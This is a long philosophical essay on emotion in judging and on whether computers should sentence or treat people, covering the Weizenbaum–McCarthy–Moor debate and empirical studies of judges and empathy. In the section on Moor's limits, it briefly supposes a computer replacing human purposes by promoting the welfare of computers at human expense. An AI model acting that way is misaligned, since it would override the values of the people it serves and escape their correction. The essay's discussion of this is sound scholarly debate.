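Most of the evidence against emotion in court concerns incidental emotion. Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, studied 9,234 first-time offenders aged 10 to 17 whom 209 Louisiana judges sentenced between 1996 and 2012. They used betting odds to identify unexpected losses by Louisiana State University's football team, which has an enormous following in the state. A loss counted as unexpected if the team had been the favourite by at least four points. In the working week after such a loss, judges imposed sentences about 32 days longer, a 6% increase on the average of 514 days. Unexpected wins had no clear effect, and neither did losses in games expected to be close.

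Several details suggest that the judges' feelings about the team were responsible. The increase was 72 days among judges with undergraduate degrees from the university, and a statistically negligible 11 days among the rest. Surprise results for other prominent college teams made no difference, nor did the Louisiana team's future games.

Black defendants seem to have been affected most. Their sentences rose by about 43 days, compared with about 5 days for white defendants, though the statistical evidence for a difference between the two groups is fairly weak. Apart from the football effect, Eren and Mocan found no racial difference in sentence length after accounting for the offence and other case characteristics. If the pattern is real, a bad mood made the judges harsher in general and also brought out a bias that their ordinary sentences did not show.

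The estimates rest on only 14 unexpected losses, and the margin of error for the average increase runs from about 6 to 58 days. The losses affected how long sentences lasted but not whether judges chose custody or probation. Nobody measured the judges' moods, and the economists can't rule out that prosecutors, defence lawyers or defendants behaved differently after a defeat.

*Heat and law enforcement* reports that on days that averaged above 90°F, courts imposed about 6.5% more confinement and dismissals fell by just under 5%. Heat may have these effects by making people irritable, but it could equally make them tired or less able to concentrate.

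### Parole rulings and meal breaks

A more famous study, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges on Israeli parole boards made over 50 days, mostly on requests for parole. Two food breaks divided each judge's day into three sessions. Prisoners succeeded about 65% of the time at the start of a session, but the rate fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after a break. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions tired the judges, who then chose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he was. However, they didn't measure fatigue or mood, and couldn't tell whether food or rest made the difference.

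This explanation works only if the cases late in a session were as strong as the early ones. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed court staff and found that the order was not random. The boards usually tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and they tended to leave until the end prisoners without lawyers, who fare worse at any time of day. Danziger's team replied that the pattern survived when they accounted for legal representation, but Chatziathanasiou points out in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (2022) that the team didn't say how much smaller it became.

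Another objection applies even if early and late prisoners do not differ. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and refusals 5.2, so a judge with six minutes left before lunch has time for a typical refusal but not for a typical favourable ruling. The psychologist Andreas Glöckner (2016) simulated a judge who was never tired or hungry but ended the session whenever the next case would have run past a 60-minute limit. The share of favourable rulings still dropped sharply towards the end of each session. The simulation assumes that the judge knows roughly how long the next case will take. Danziger's team said that judges learned the details only when the prisoner appeared, while Chatziathanasiou thinks the thickness of a file might be enough to go on.

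The size of the drop has also made people suspicious. The psychologist Daniel Lakens argued that if hunger affected people's minds that strongly, society would fall into minor chaos shortly before noon every day.

Two of the original researchers have since studied new data from the same setting. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) examined 804 rulings from 82 days and found that the success rate fell from about 60% to about 30% within a session. The decline appeared both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without, and there was little sign that judges were planning their time as Glöckner supposed. A prisoner's place in the queue therefore probably matters, though about half as much as the first study suggested. A study by an independent team in another country would be a stronger test.

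Hunger looks like a doubtful explanation for judges' harshness. Wu (2026), in *A Computational and Robustness Reproduction*, reran an analysis of court cases in Pakistan and India during Ramadan and reproduced its main result, that each additional hour of fasting raised Muslim judges' acquittal rates by about 10%. Fasting for Ramadan has a religious meaning that a late lunch does not, so the two aren't quite comparable, but hungry judges are evidently not always harsh.

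People who favour AI in courts often cite the parole study as evidence that human judges are arbitrary. Chatziathanasiou objects that such weak evidence makes courts look worse than they are and distorts the comparison with machines, which may introduce biases of their own.

### Sympathy for one person

Research on charity complicates the division between helpful integral emotion and harmful incidental emotion. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic invited people to donate some of the $5 they had just earned. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Psychologists call this the identified victim effect. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* (Dickert, Kleber and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes it from the tendency for donations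 to fall as the number of victims rises.

Sympathy for Rokia is an integral emotion, since it concerns the person the money would help. Yet it seems to mislead donors, because few of them would say on reflection that one child matters more than millions. A similar distortion could arise in court, where a judge sees the defendant in person but can only estimate the chance that the defendant might harm someone later. Hume's judge, who corrects for distance by taking a general point of view, would have to correct for this too.

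But the effect is unreliable, more so for donations than for sympathy. In the studies in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a child made people feel more but did not make them willing to donate more. In one study, people who read a personal letter from parents to a child with cancer were willing to give less than people who read a description of the hospital's work. *The elusive power of the individual victim* also reports no difference between appeals for one victim and appeals for many.

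Unrelated moods may explain some of the inconsistency. In *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, Sabato and Kogut (2021) put people into good or bad moods before asking them to donate. Those in a bad mood gave more to an identified victim than to unidentified people, while those in a good mood showed no such preference. The induced mood had changed how much people's feelings about the recipients affected their giving.

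The evidence that emotion helps decisions and the evidence that it harms them conflict less than they first appear to. A person can consistently believe that Damasio's patients needed more feeling about their own choices and that Louisiana's judges needed less feeling about football. In practice, though, people can't easily keep the first kind of feeling and discard the second. Psychologists whom Eren and Mocan quote found that incidental emotions carry over "without awareness", so a judge who is angry about a game may experience the anger as a response to the defendant.

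### Applying the evidence to machines

These experiments all tested people, whose brains already use emotion to make decisions. When damage to one brain region makes a person choose badly, we can infer that the person depended on that region, but not that a system built differently would need an equivalent. Similarly, a petrol car stopping when its fuel pump fails doesn't show whether an electric car needs one.

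A very simple program could do well at the Iowa Gambling Task by trying every deck and then always picking the one with the best average result so far. Like people, it might at first choose the deck that pays $100 nine times in a row. When the tenth card costs $1,250, the deck's average falls from a gain of $100 a card to a loss of $25, and the program moves to another deck. Unlike some of Damasio's patients, the program always acts on what it has recorded. Maia and McClelland note that many theories explain unconscious learning in people without bodily feeling, through changes in the strength of connections in a neural network.

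However, the program has an advantage that a judge lacks, because the researchers had already decided that money was what counted and gave every card a dollar value. Damasio's patients struggled most in daily life, where nobody scores each choice. Nobody scores a judge's sentencing choices either, so success at the card game would not show that a program could weigh a defendant's remorse against the seriousness of the crime.

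## Weizenbaum's case for limits and the replies of McCarthy and Moor

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that a program should not sentence anyone, even if it learned to weigh remorse against the seriousness of a crime and did it well. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) started a quarrel with other computer scientists, above all with John McCarthy, who ran the artificial intelligence laboratory at Stanford University. Moor joined the argument three years later with a reply that was calmer than McCarthy's and in some ways harder to answer.

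### ELIZA and the computer therapist

Weizenbaum fled Nazi Germany with his parents in 1936 and wrote banking software for General Electric before MIT hired him, according to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. His paper *A Computer Program for the Study of Natural Language Communication* explains that a key word in the user's sentence triggered a rule for taking the sentence apart, and a second rule reassembled the pieces as a reply. The program could turn "I am" plus any other words into "How long have you been" plus the same words. This worked whatever the words meant, as Weizenbaum pointed out in a passage quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. When ELIZA found no rule to apply, it printed a phrase like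 "please go on".

The best-known version imitated a kind of psychotherapist who often repeats a patient's remark as a question. Weizenbaum considered it a gimmick, but his secretary, who had seen him create it, soon asked him to leave the room so she could use it in private. Some psychiatrists also saw a future for such programs. In *A computer method of psychotherapy*, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) proposed one for treating patients. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, Kenneth Colby's program, Doctor, later moved into McCarthy's laboratory. Weizenbaum was shocked, because he had assumed that helping someone with emotional problems required sharing in the experience of those problems and coming to understand them through empathy.

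The secretary's request shows less than Weizenbaum thought. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, asked whether ELIZA's users were really confused, or whether many found the exchange useful while knowing they were at best talking to themselves. He thought a machine might help patients understand themselves, much as a book can.

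The psychiatrists' enthusiasm is better evidence for Weizenbaum's concern, because they knew how little the program did. Anyone who thought a few rules for rearranging sentences could be developed into therapy must already have had a rather mechanical idea of what therapists do. Weizenbaum believed that computers had strengthened an older tendency for people to form "an ever more mechanistic image" of themselves, as he put it in a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*.

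### The argument from alien experience

McCarthy's draft review listed the book's main points, the first being that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, denied having said this and quoted his own statement that he saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer could in principle reach. He also thought it wrong to argue that computers could never do something merely because nobody yet knew how. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) adds that he was willing to grant that a computer might one day develop a sense of itself.

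His argument starts from that concession:

1. Nobody can say in advance how intelligent a computer might become.
2. What an intelligent being understands depends on its socialisation, by which Weizenbaum means the knowledge it acquires from its experience of the world.
3. A computer's experience must differ from a human being's, so its intelligence will always be alien to human intelligence over a certain range of human affairs.
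4. Judging people and treating their mental troubles fall within that range.
5. So people ought not to give computers these tasks, even if a computer would sometimes get the answer right.

Weizenbaum takes the last step in a passage that Moor later quoted, writing that computers can make judicial decisions and may even arrive at "correct" ones, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". This is a principled limit, because he objects to the grounds of the decision rather than the number of mistakes. The book also contains a contingent limit, that since nobody now knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". A wise computer would remove that objection, but not the one about alien experience, unless something could become wise about human beings without having lived as one.

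Weizenbaum didn't explain which human experiences a judge needs. *Human-like Computers* quotes him as saying that the difference between human and machine socialisation is so obvious that asking about it seems "ludicrous, if indeed not obscene". Lederberg, who disliked much of the book, offered an answer he found persuasive, that compassion and judgment need a lifetime of being human, or "in a word, of having shared love". Weizenbaum came closer to an answer in 2008, two months before he died, when he told a panel at Davos that an artificial companion "was never a child" and "has no history". For example, a judge who was once a frightened 15-year-old may recognise bravado in a juvenile defendant that the case file records as a lack of remorse.

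Weizenbaum's argument rests on the distinction in his book's subtitle, *From Judgment to Calculation*. dusan's *Joseph Weizenbaum* (2010) quotes a summary in which deciding is a computation that someone could eventually program, while choosing is the product of judgment. A person who judges can take emotions into account, and can compare apples with oranges without first turning each into a number. In these terms, Samuel's checkers program decided but did not choose, because it assigned a number to every feature of the board that it considered. Moor uses "decision" more broadly, to include weighing options, so he and Weizenbaum can appear to disagree about whether computers decide when they are only using the word differently.

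One difficulty with the distinction is that a judge who imposes four years instead of three has, in effect, put remorse and harm on a common scale. A statistician with enough of that judge's past sentences might find a weighted sum that reproduced them fairly well. This doesn't refute Weizenbaum, who allowed that a computer might match a judge's answers. But his argument then depends entirely on how the judge reaches the answer, and he needs to explain why that should matter to the defendant.

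In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976) tried to fill in that explanation. He read the book as combining the moral premise that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than "whole persons" with the premise that computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore aspects of experience that no language can describe. Weizenbaum (1976) told him by email that the review was "sufficiently deep" to deserve a careful answer, which he had no time to write, and did not object to the summary.

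Weizenbaum still needs another premise to conclude that computers should stay out of human affairs. Human judges never fully understand the people they sentence either, so if full understanding were necessary, nobody could sentence anyone. Buchanan also points out that treating people as anonymous is sometimes good, as when they vote. The missing premise must therefore be a requirement that human judges can meet and computers cannot. Weizenbaum came closest to stating one in his dispute with McCarthy about therapy.

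### The applications he would have ruled out

In his last chapter, Weizenbaum describes two kinds of computer application that people should avoid or at least approach with great caution. He calls the first kind obscene, meaning that the very thought of it "ought to give rise to feelings of disgust" in any civilised person. His example is a proposal to connect an animal's visual system and brain to a computer. He also includes any project that would replace a person with a computer in a role that calls for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", so his objection covers computer therapy.

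The other kind has irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee. His example is automatic speech recognition, which the US Defense Department was paying researchers to develop. Weizenbaum thought the department saw the project as a step towards an automated battlefield, and that governments would use it to listen in on telephone calls. He cited a 1975 newspaper report that the National Security Agency was already using computers to sort through intercepted cables and telexes, and inferred that it did not do the same with telephone calls only because computers could not yet transcribe speech. Lederberg shared the worry about wiretapping but noted that the same technology could free millions of office workers from typing up other people's words. Buchanan objected that almost any worthwhile research on energy, communication or transport would have unforeseeable side effects, so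 the rule would forbid far too much.

The appeal to disgust has a different weakness. Weizenbaum says that these projects ought to disgust everyone, but his colleagues were working on some of them, and anyone who doesn't already share the reaction will want to know why they should. People also disagree about whether such reactions count as evidence at all. Weizenbaum didn't claim much authority for his own. In a passage quoted by the Canadian writer Stephen Downes, he admits that his judgments "have themselves no moral force except on myself", and he asks other scientists to find the courage to consult their own consciences.

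Buchanan replied that since nobody knows what another person's conscience tells them, "we do not necessarily feel safer knowing it has been consulted". He was more troubled by a passage where Weizenbaum asks why the duty not to treat life as an object should need any explanation. If scientists stop a line of research without giving reasons, Buchanan says, the public and its representatives cannot make informed decisions about it. The same is true of machine sentencing, where a private conviction may be a good enough reason for one programmer to refuse the work, but a law banning it needs reasons that everyone else can examine.

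Weizenbaum later offered computer scientists a minimal rule, quoted in Fuchs-Kittowski (2023): "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". Hardly anyone would reject it, but it doesn't settle whether computers should sentence offenders or treat patients, because people ought to do both. McCarthy had already made the same point in 1976 and Weizenbaum had agreed, but they differed over tasks that somebody has to do.

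### McCarthy's objections

Weizenbaum sent his response to McCarthy's draft review on 16 April 1976. McCarthy answered within two days and challenged him to a public debate at MIT. Much of what they wrote concerned the Vietnam War, academic appointments and each other's manners. But in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) also attacked the claim that different experience prevents understanding. He countered that people who can neither see nor hear "develop world-views surprisingly similar" to those of people without such disabilities, even though their experience is very different.

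This is a good objection to the general claim that a being with different experience must remain alien, but it is less convincing when applied to computers. A deafblind child gets hungry, depends on adults, feels pain and affection, and will die, so the child shares most of what Weizenbaum and Lederberg thought important. McCarthy's example shows that people can do without two major channels of information about the human world, but not that they could do without living a human life.

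The example does show how much people can learn through language about experiences they have never had. Weizenbaum wrote before there were programs that learned from enormous quantities of human writing, including confessions, court records and novels. Such a program has a sort of second-hand socialisation, which makes it harder to say that human concerns are simply foreign to it. A defender of Weizenbaum would answer that reading about shame is not the same as having been ashamed. That is true, but the defender would still have to show that the difference would make the program's judgment worse or unacceptable.

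Ten years later McCarthy dropped the demand for similar experience. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, says that a program might one day study people by scientific experiment and know more about them than they do themselves, just as humans know more about bacteria and dogs than bacteria and dogs do. He calls this only an opinion and says it is too early to work on the problem. But the comparison with dogs also raises an objection. A vet may understand a dog's illness far better than the dog does, but a patient would have some reason to complain about a therapist who saw them as a vet sees a dog.

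McCarthy also objected that Weizenbaum blamed reason for the results of bad reasoning. Weizenbaum had associated "logicality" with American policy in Vietnam. McCarthy replied that when someone puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, the fault lies in the assumptions, and there is no need to criticise rationality as well. This seems right when the problem is wrong answers. If a model of a war counts enemy dead but leaves out civilian suffering, the remedy is a better model.

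Weizenbaum could answer McCarthy in two ways. First, he could say, as Buchanan summarizes him, that some of what matters can't be put into a model, so correcting the model's assumptions would never be enough. To support this, he would need an example of something a judge can take into account but nobody could ever convey to a program. By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy had once asked him what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered his own question with "nothing". Weizenbaum called the question itself "a monstrous obscenity" instead of giving an example. Second, he could point out that he objected to machine judges even when they answered correctly, so McCarthy's point about wrong answers doesn't address his objection.

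McCarthy's last objection was to the word "obscenity". He asked Weizenbaum to define it and to say how a graduate student in AI could be sure of not being guilty of it. McCarthy said that once people regard research as obscene, they begin to ask how to prevent it, and he thought a movement to give outsiders power of approval over science was already under way. Weizenbaum came closest to a definition in his remark about what ought to disgust civilised people, but that would not help the student, who would need to know beforehand which projects deserved disgust.

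### Curing people and treating them as whole

Psychotherapy was a clear test of the disagreement between Weizenbaum and McCarthy, because both thought that human beings should sometimes practise it. McCarthy saw no objection to machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation on the front of the brain, also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what harm it does to the patient. He believed that machine therapy would give people a damaging idea of what it is to be human.

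Weizenbaum explained this with the example of surgeons, who could not cut into a patient without some psychological distance. He accepted that many professions need such detachment at times. But after years of seeing patients as objects to cut and sew, he argued, many surgeons come to see everyone that way, including themselves. A good surgeon still perceives the patient as a whole person "somewhere in his inner being". Weizenbaum thought it even more important that nobody put patients in a position that encourages them to see themselves as mere objects, and he feared that therapy from a computer would necessarily do this.

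Weizenbaum's example of the surgeon comes closer to a requirement that people can meet and computers cannot. He asks the surgeon to keep a regard for the patient as a person through a period of detachment, which doesn't require complete understanding. A computer with no inner life could not have that regard, however much information it had about the patient. But the harm he describes is to the patient's self-image, which is a different matter because we could find out whether it occurs.

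McCarthy replied that he would rather say that lobotomy does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. If damage to the person means that a treatment has failed, then a proper test of machine therapy would look for the damage that Weizenbaum feared. McCarthy wanted any such program to go through medicine's usual tests for effectiveness and side effects, and Lederberg also thought its usefulness should be established by evidence. If patients in such trials did not come to think less of themselves, Weizenbaum's claim that the harm is inevitable would be wrong. He could still believe that machine therapy would harm human culture, which no clinical trial could measure.

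Lederberg questioned that cultural claim too. Weizenbaum's experience of Nazi Germany had led him to fear what happens when people regard one another as machines. Lederberg replied that the most savage tyrannies he could find in history, including Nazism, had never doubted that living beings have a special vital force, but had merely thought that their own people had more than an equal share of it.

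McCarthy was less permissive in practice than his argument might suggest. He supported no existing psychotherapy program and thought that work on one was premature until people understood the mind better. Weizenbaum thought the attempt was obscene, so neither man would have let a computer treat patients in 1976. Some American states have since restricted the practice by law.

Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, took a position between them. He agreed that an "enormous cultural gulf" would separate people from any intelligent computer. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (Kuipers, 1976), he says that a psychiatrist or a judge must share a great deal of culture with the people they deal with, so a computer would be unsuitable for either job. But he calls this a technical judgment, not a moral one. He accepts nearly everything Weizenbaum says about alien experience, but the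 limit he draws from it is only contingent, because a computer that somehow crossed the gulf would no longer be unsuitable.

### Moor's test of competence

Moor thought that both enthusiasts and critics of AI claimed to know things that only evidence could show. In 1958 the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that computers would "in the visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus concluded that further significant progress was extremely unlikely. Moor held that how well a computer can do a given intellectual task is an empirical question, and that for most tasks nobody yet knew whether computers would match humans. Dreyfus's forecast has since failed, which supports Moor's view that nobody had enough evidence to make it.

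Moor applied this to Weizenbaum's claim that a computer is an outsider to human affairs, which he said "confuses lack of information with lack of competence". An outsider who knows nothing about a community will judge its affairs badly, but an informed outsider may judge them well. A doctor from elsewhere may make better medical decisions for a remote community than any of its members, and a computer may be very good at deciding how to treat a bacterial infection even though it never has one.

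Both examples are medical, which makes them easier than Weizenbaum's. The doctor and the patients at least share the experience of being human, and the bacteria behave the same way whatever anyone feels about them. Moor recognised that judges and psychiatrists work under fuzzier standards, and he thought these standards require a different kind of evidence.

Every bet on a horse race turns out right or wrong, so we can judge a gambler by their record. A gambler who keeps picking winners doesn't need to explain how, and good explanations don't make up for repeated losses. But nobody can count how many "correct" grades a professor has given, so anyone assessing the grading has to ask for the professor's reasons. The less clear the standard for a correct decision, the more we have to rely on reasons rather than the record.

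Moor's example of a computer that could give reasons was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. It had more than 200 rules, each linking conditions to a conclusion or an action. It prompted the doctor for test results, allergies and the site of the infection, and it could show why a piece of information was needed or how it had reached its advice. A doctor could therefore check a recommendation without knowing how often the program had been right before. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases, though the experts sometimes disagreed with one another.

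Moor extends this to courts, where he says it is at least conceivable that a computer would justify its rulings with anything from detailed precedents to "a superb philosophical theory of justice". If legal experts judged these justifications at least as good as their own, that would be evidence that the computer was competent. Weizenbaum had said that the bases of the computer's decisions must always be unacceptable, but he did not make clear whether he meant its internal workings or the reasons it could give. Moor argues that Weizenbaum had not proved the claim in either sense.

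MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules that had produced its advice, but another system could reach a criminal sentence in one way and compose a persuasive justification in another. A panel of experts would then admire reasons that had played no part in the outcome. Human judges can do this too, as Seneca's angry commander Piso did. Moor knew that a program with hidden faults might still perform well in general. He allows that examining a program's internal operation can be very useful, but for fuzzy decisions it looks closer to essential than he thought.

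His empirical approach also made him suspicious of computers' authority. "The computer says so" should carry no weight, he writes, unless someone has rigorously tested the computer's competence at that task. A company might announce that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff when the computer had only identified the 20% of employees with the least seniority.

### Three rules that fail and one that Moor keeps

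Moor says that even if computers became good at a wide range of important decisions, people might still want to forbid them from making some. He considers three rules for doing so, which he calls "dubious maxims", and rejects each by giving a case where following it would have much worse results than breaking it.

- **Computers should never make decisions that humans want to make.** People enjoy running their own lives, and a computer that told them which shoe to put on first would be a pointless intrusion. But if a computer made certain medical decisions so much better than people that it saved many lives, the wish to decide would not be a strong enough reason to refuse.
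- **Computers should never make decisions that humans can make more competently.** Some work, such as a long space voyage or certain factory jobs, is so dull or dangerous that it would be better to accept somewhat poorer decisions from a computer than to make people do it.
- **Computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override.** Moor imagines that computers drive cars far more safely than people, and that accidents soar whenever people take back control. In that case there would be a good argument for not letting them.

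These counterexamples reject more than Weizenbaum's position. The second also counts against treating a contingent limit as absolute, since it allows a machine to decide even when it is known to be worse. The third does not distinguish giving up control over single decisions from giving up control over whether to keep delegating them. A society could prevent passengers from grabbing the wheel and still keep the power to take every computer off the road. Moor says that people have a continuing responsibility to ask whether a computer is competent and why it is better to use one, which would be pointless if they could not act on the answer. So his example supports giving up only the first kind of control.

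In all three counterexamples, Moor also assumes that better results justify handing over the decision. He says that people should regard computer decision-making "instrumentally", as a means of promoting their values. Weizenbaum's book is an attack on instrumental reason in human affairs, and Lederberg complained that this made it hard to argue with him about any particular policy. Someone who thinks that a defendant has a claim to a human judge would not give up that claim because a computer would reduce crime, just as most people would not give up trials for that reason. Moor's examples show that following the three rules sometimes leads to much worse results, but a rule of this kind could still be worth keeping.

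Moor does keep one limit, which is that computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values should be, or how to rank them. These include human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. His test of competence cannot be applied to these ends, because people judge decisions by them and have no further ends by which to judge the ends themselves. He says that since people want computers to work for human purposes, they will obviously want to stop computers from replacing those purposes, for instance by promoting the welfare of computers at human expense.

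This limit resembles Hume's division of labour between reason and passion. It is also a limit in principle, because no record of good performance could show that a computer should be allowed to choose. Moor thought it would exclude very little in practice, since people rarely change their basic values.

### Values inside the decision

Deborah Johnson, a computer ethicist at the University of Virginia, doubts that anyone could follow Moor's rule. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025), she argues that we cannot keep the choice of values away from computers, because of the nature of values and the way they are intertwined in computer decision-making.

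Moor's own examples support her point. A computer that drives a car down a wet street must choose a speed, and any speed above zero puts pedestrians at some risk to save the passengers time. A program that recommends antibiotics may have to choose between a drug more likely to clear the infection and one less likely to harm the kidneys. Life, comfort and convenience are the sort of ends Moor had in mind, and his limit covers both these ends and the priorities among them. If every such trade-off counts as setting a priority, the limit forbids almost all the delegation he wanted to allow.

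Moor could answer that these are not basic priorities. People have already decided that pedestrians' lives matter more than a few minutes of travelling time, and the car only applies that priority on a particular street. This answer works for easy cases, but it works less well for sentencing. People agree that what an offender deserves and public safety both matter, but they have never agreed on how much of one to give up for the other. Whoever applies these values to a particular defendant therefore does much of the ranking.

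A better answer would distinguish between having a built-in value and choosing it. Officials who set a risk tool's threshold for "high risk" make a value judgment that the tool only applies. Johnson would then be right that values are present throughout computer decisions, but Moor could still insist that they come from people. This answer works well for a system like MYCIN, whose rules experts could read one by one.

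Moor's limit works less well for a system that has learned from thousands of past sentencing decisions. Such a system might take eight months off for an early guilty plea and two for a troubled childhood, although no legislature had voted for those figures and no programmer had typed them in. The computer would not have chosen them in any ordinary sense either. To respect Moor's limit, somebody would have to find out how the system ranked these factors, and approve or correct the ranking before it sentenced anyone. If nobody could find out, his principle would rule the system out. Moor would then agree with Weizenbaum about that court, but his reason would be that people could not check the machine's priorities, rather than that it lacked the experience of a human childhood.

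## Whether good judgment requires feeling

Weizenbaum never said which parts of a human childhood a judge needs, but the most likely ones are emotional experiences of being frightened, ashamed or loved. The claim that a judge needs feelings could mean at least three things. A machine without them might overlook something in the case or give it the wrong weight. It might pass the right sentence but not for the right reasons. Or it might not be making a moral judgment at all, because nothing matters to it. Performance tests could refute the first claim, but they have little bearing on the other two.

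### What a machine might miss

People who want more automated decisions often argue that human decisions are so bad that machines must do better. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this the "Awful Human Argument". They accept that people are often biased, slow and impulsive, but argue that a machine decides differently from a person without these faults, partly because it has no emotions. Following Nussbaum, they treat emotions as an awareness of what is valuable, which would make emotions useful to anyone deciding about other people's lives.

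College admissions is one of Solove and Matsumi's examples. The most consistent method would be to rank applicants by grades and test scores. But colleges also want to admit some people with unusual histories and put together a varied class, so they depart from the ranking in ways that don't follow any single principle. Solove and Matsumi think this is hard for machines, which "struggle when told to do inconsistent things".

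Some of this doesn't require feeling, since a program could balance the class quite well if it looked at the whole class instead of one file at a time. It is harder to decide how much an unusual history should make up for a lower grade. Solove and Matsumi see the same problem in deciding how much a risk of reoffending should add to a sentence. Hume would agree that reasoning alone can't settle this. But the college or the legislature could choose the weight and give it to the machine, so the example shows that somebody has to care about the answer, not that whoever applies it must. Solove and Matsumi also leave room for better machines, writing that algorithms are "not yet prepared" for the emotional and moral side of such decisions and might never be.

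In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, DeVita tries to explain why machines might never be able to. He imagines an emergency room after a motorway pile-up, with too few doctors for the injured. The doctors must weigh the severity of each person's injuries against age, likely complications and available staff, and revise their plans as people get worse or more ambulances arrive. DeVita thinks they can do this because years of dealing with other people have taught them what people owe one another. A program that has only studied records of past choices has not learned this way, and he doubts that data could capture what the doctors know.

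DeVita also presents the opposing case fairly. The philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg propose asking many people which features of a case matter morally, training a system on their judgments, removing the influence of features such as race, and adding ethical rules. If that system sorted the injured as well as experienced doctors do, DeVita could still say that it lacked their moral knowledge, but he could no longer cite its mistakes as evidence.

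Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, consider it plausible that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that are essential to human moral decisions. Even so, something else might serve the same function in a machine. A doctor's alarm at a patient's grey skin directs attention to that patient, and a monitor that triggers an alert when blood pressure falls serves part of that function without feeling. Whether anything could fully replace emotion in this way is a question about performance. The most detailed argument that nothing could comes from medicine.

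### Empathy at the bedside

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that empathic AI is impossible, unethical or both. They object to using AI for the part of medicine that depends on a patient feeling understood, but not for reading scans or managing hospital beds.

One account divides empathy into three components. Cognitive empathy is recognising what someone feels, emotional empathy is being moved by it, and motivational empathy is wanting to help. On this account, AI will probably become good at the cognitive kind. But psychopaths can be good at it too, and use it to manipulate people, so a machine that had only this component might be dangerous. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* makes the same distinction and adds that it is untrue when a program writes as though it shares someone's sorrow.

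Montemayor and colleagues cite studies of how empathy affects patients. A patient may mention with obvious anxiety that a headache "just kept coming back", and say more only if the doctor seems to understand why it matters. Patients ignore about half of all medical recommendations. They are more likely to follow them if they trust the doctor, and that trust depends heavily on whether the doctor seems genuinely worried when they describe something worrying. People who feel their doctor empathised while telling them they had cancer also cope better and seek treatment more actively.

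All these benefits come from what the patient perceives. A doctor who felt nothing but acted superbly would presumably get the same results, and perhaps a machine would too. Montemayor and colleagues accept that the person giving empathy need not have any particular conscious experience. But they say the giver must attend to this patient's emotions as they change, and do so out of a wish to help. AI has no such wish, so any help it gives is accidental.

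"Accidental" seems the wrong word for a system that reliably detects anxiety because its designers trained it to. A smoke alarm doesn't want to save anyone, but it goes off in a fire because it was built to. If a machine helped patients as dependably as a good doctor does, its lack of any wish to help might still be a reason to object, but not on the grounds that patients got worse care.

The ethical half of their argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on how well the machine performs. A patient with dementia may feel less lonely because they believe a talking robot cares, but Montemayor and colleagues think that comforting people by deceiving them fails to respect them. They are less worried about patients who know they are talking to a program, which might work as a kind of intelligent diary. They object only to calling it empathy, because hospitals short of money could use the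 word to justify cutting the hours staff spend with patients. That fear is reasonable, though it concerns hospital budgets more than the nature of machines.

*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which AI could plausibly do. Anyone who says that AI fails because it cannot feel is therefore holding it to a stricter standard than doctors. *Why care resists coding* replies that a simulation can copy the surface of empathy without its moral basis, but it also discusses how human empathy goes wrong, for instance when carers project their own feelings onto a patient.

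### Ratings, labels and tests

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, published in 2025 by Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht, reports four experiments. The 556 participants read short accounts of good and bad personal experiences, along with replies written by people or an AI model. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, even when the human writers were trained crisis-line responders and when participants knew which replies came from the AI.

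This is evidence against the claim that a machine without feelings will miss what a distressed person needs to hear. The evidence is limited because the raters had not gone through the experiences themselves, and writing a single reply is much easier than treating someone for months. University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* blames such results on working conditions that leave doctors little time or energy for patients. It calls for research on what happens to patients, including missed diagnoses and bad advice, instead of more ratings of how empathic a reply sounds. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, is more hopeful. It acknowledges serious pitfalls but argues that AI's expressions of empathy could improve people's lives, partly because they lack some of the biases of human empathy.

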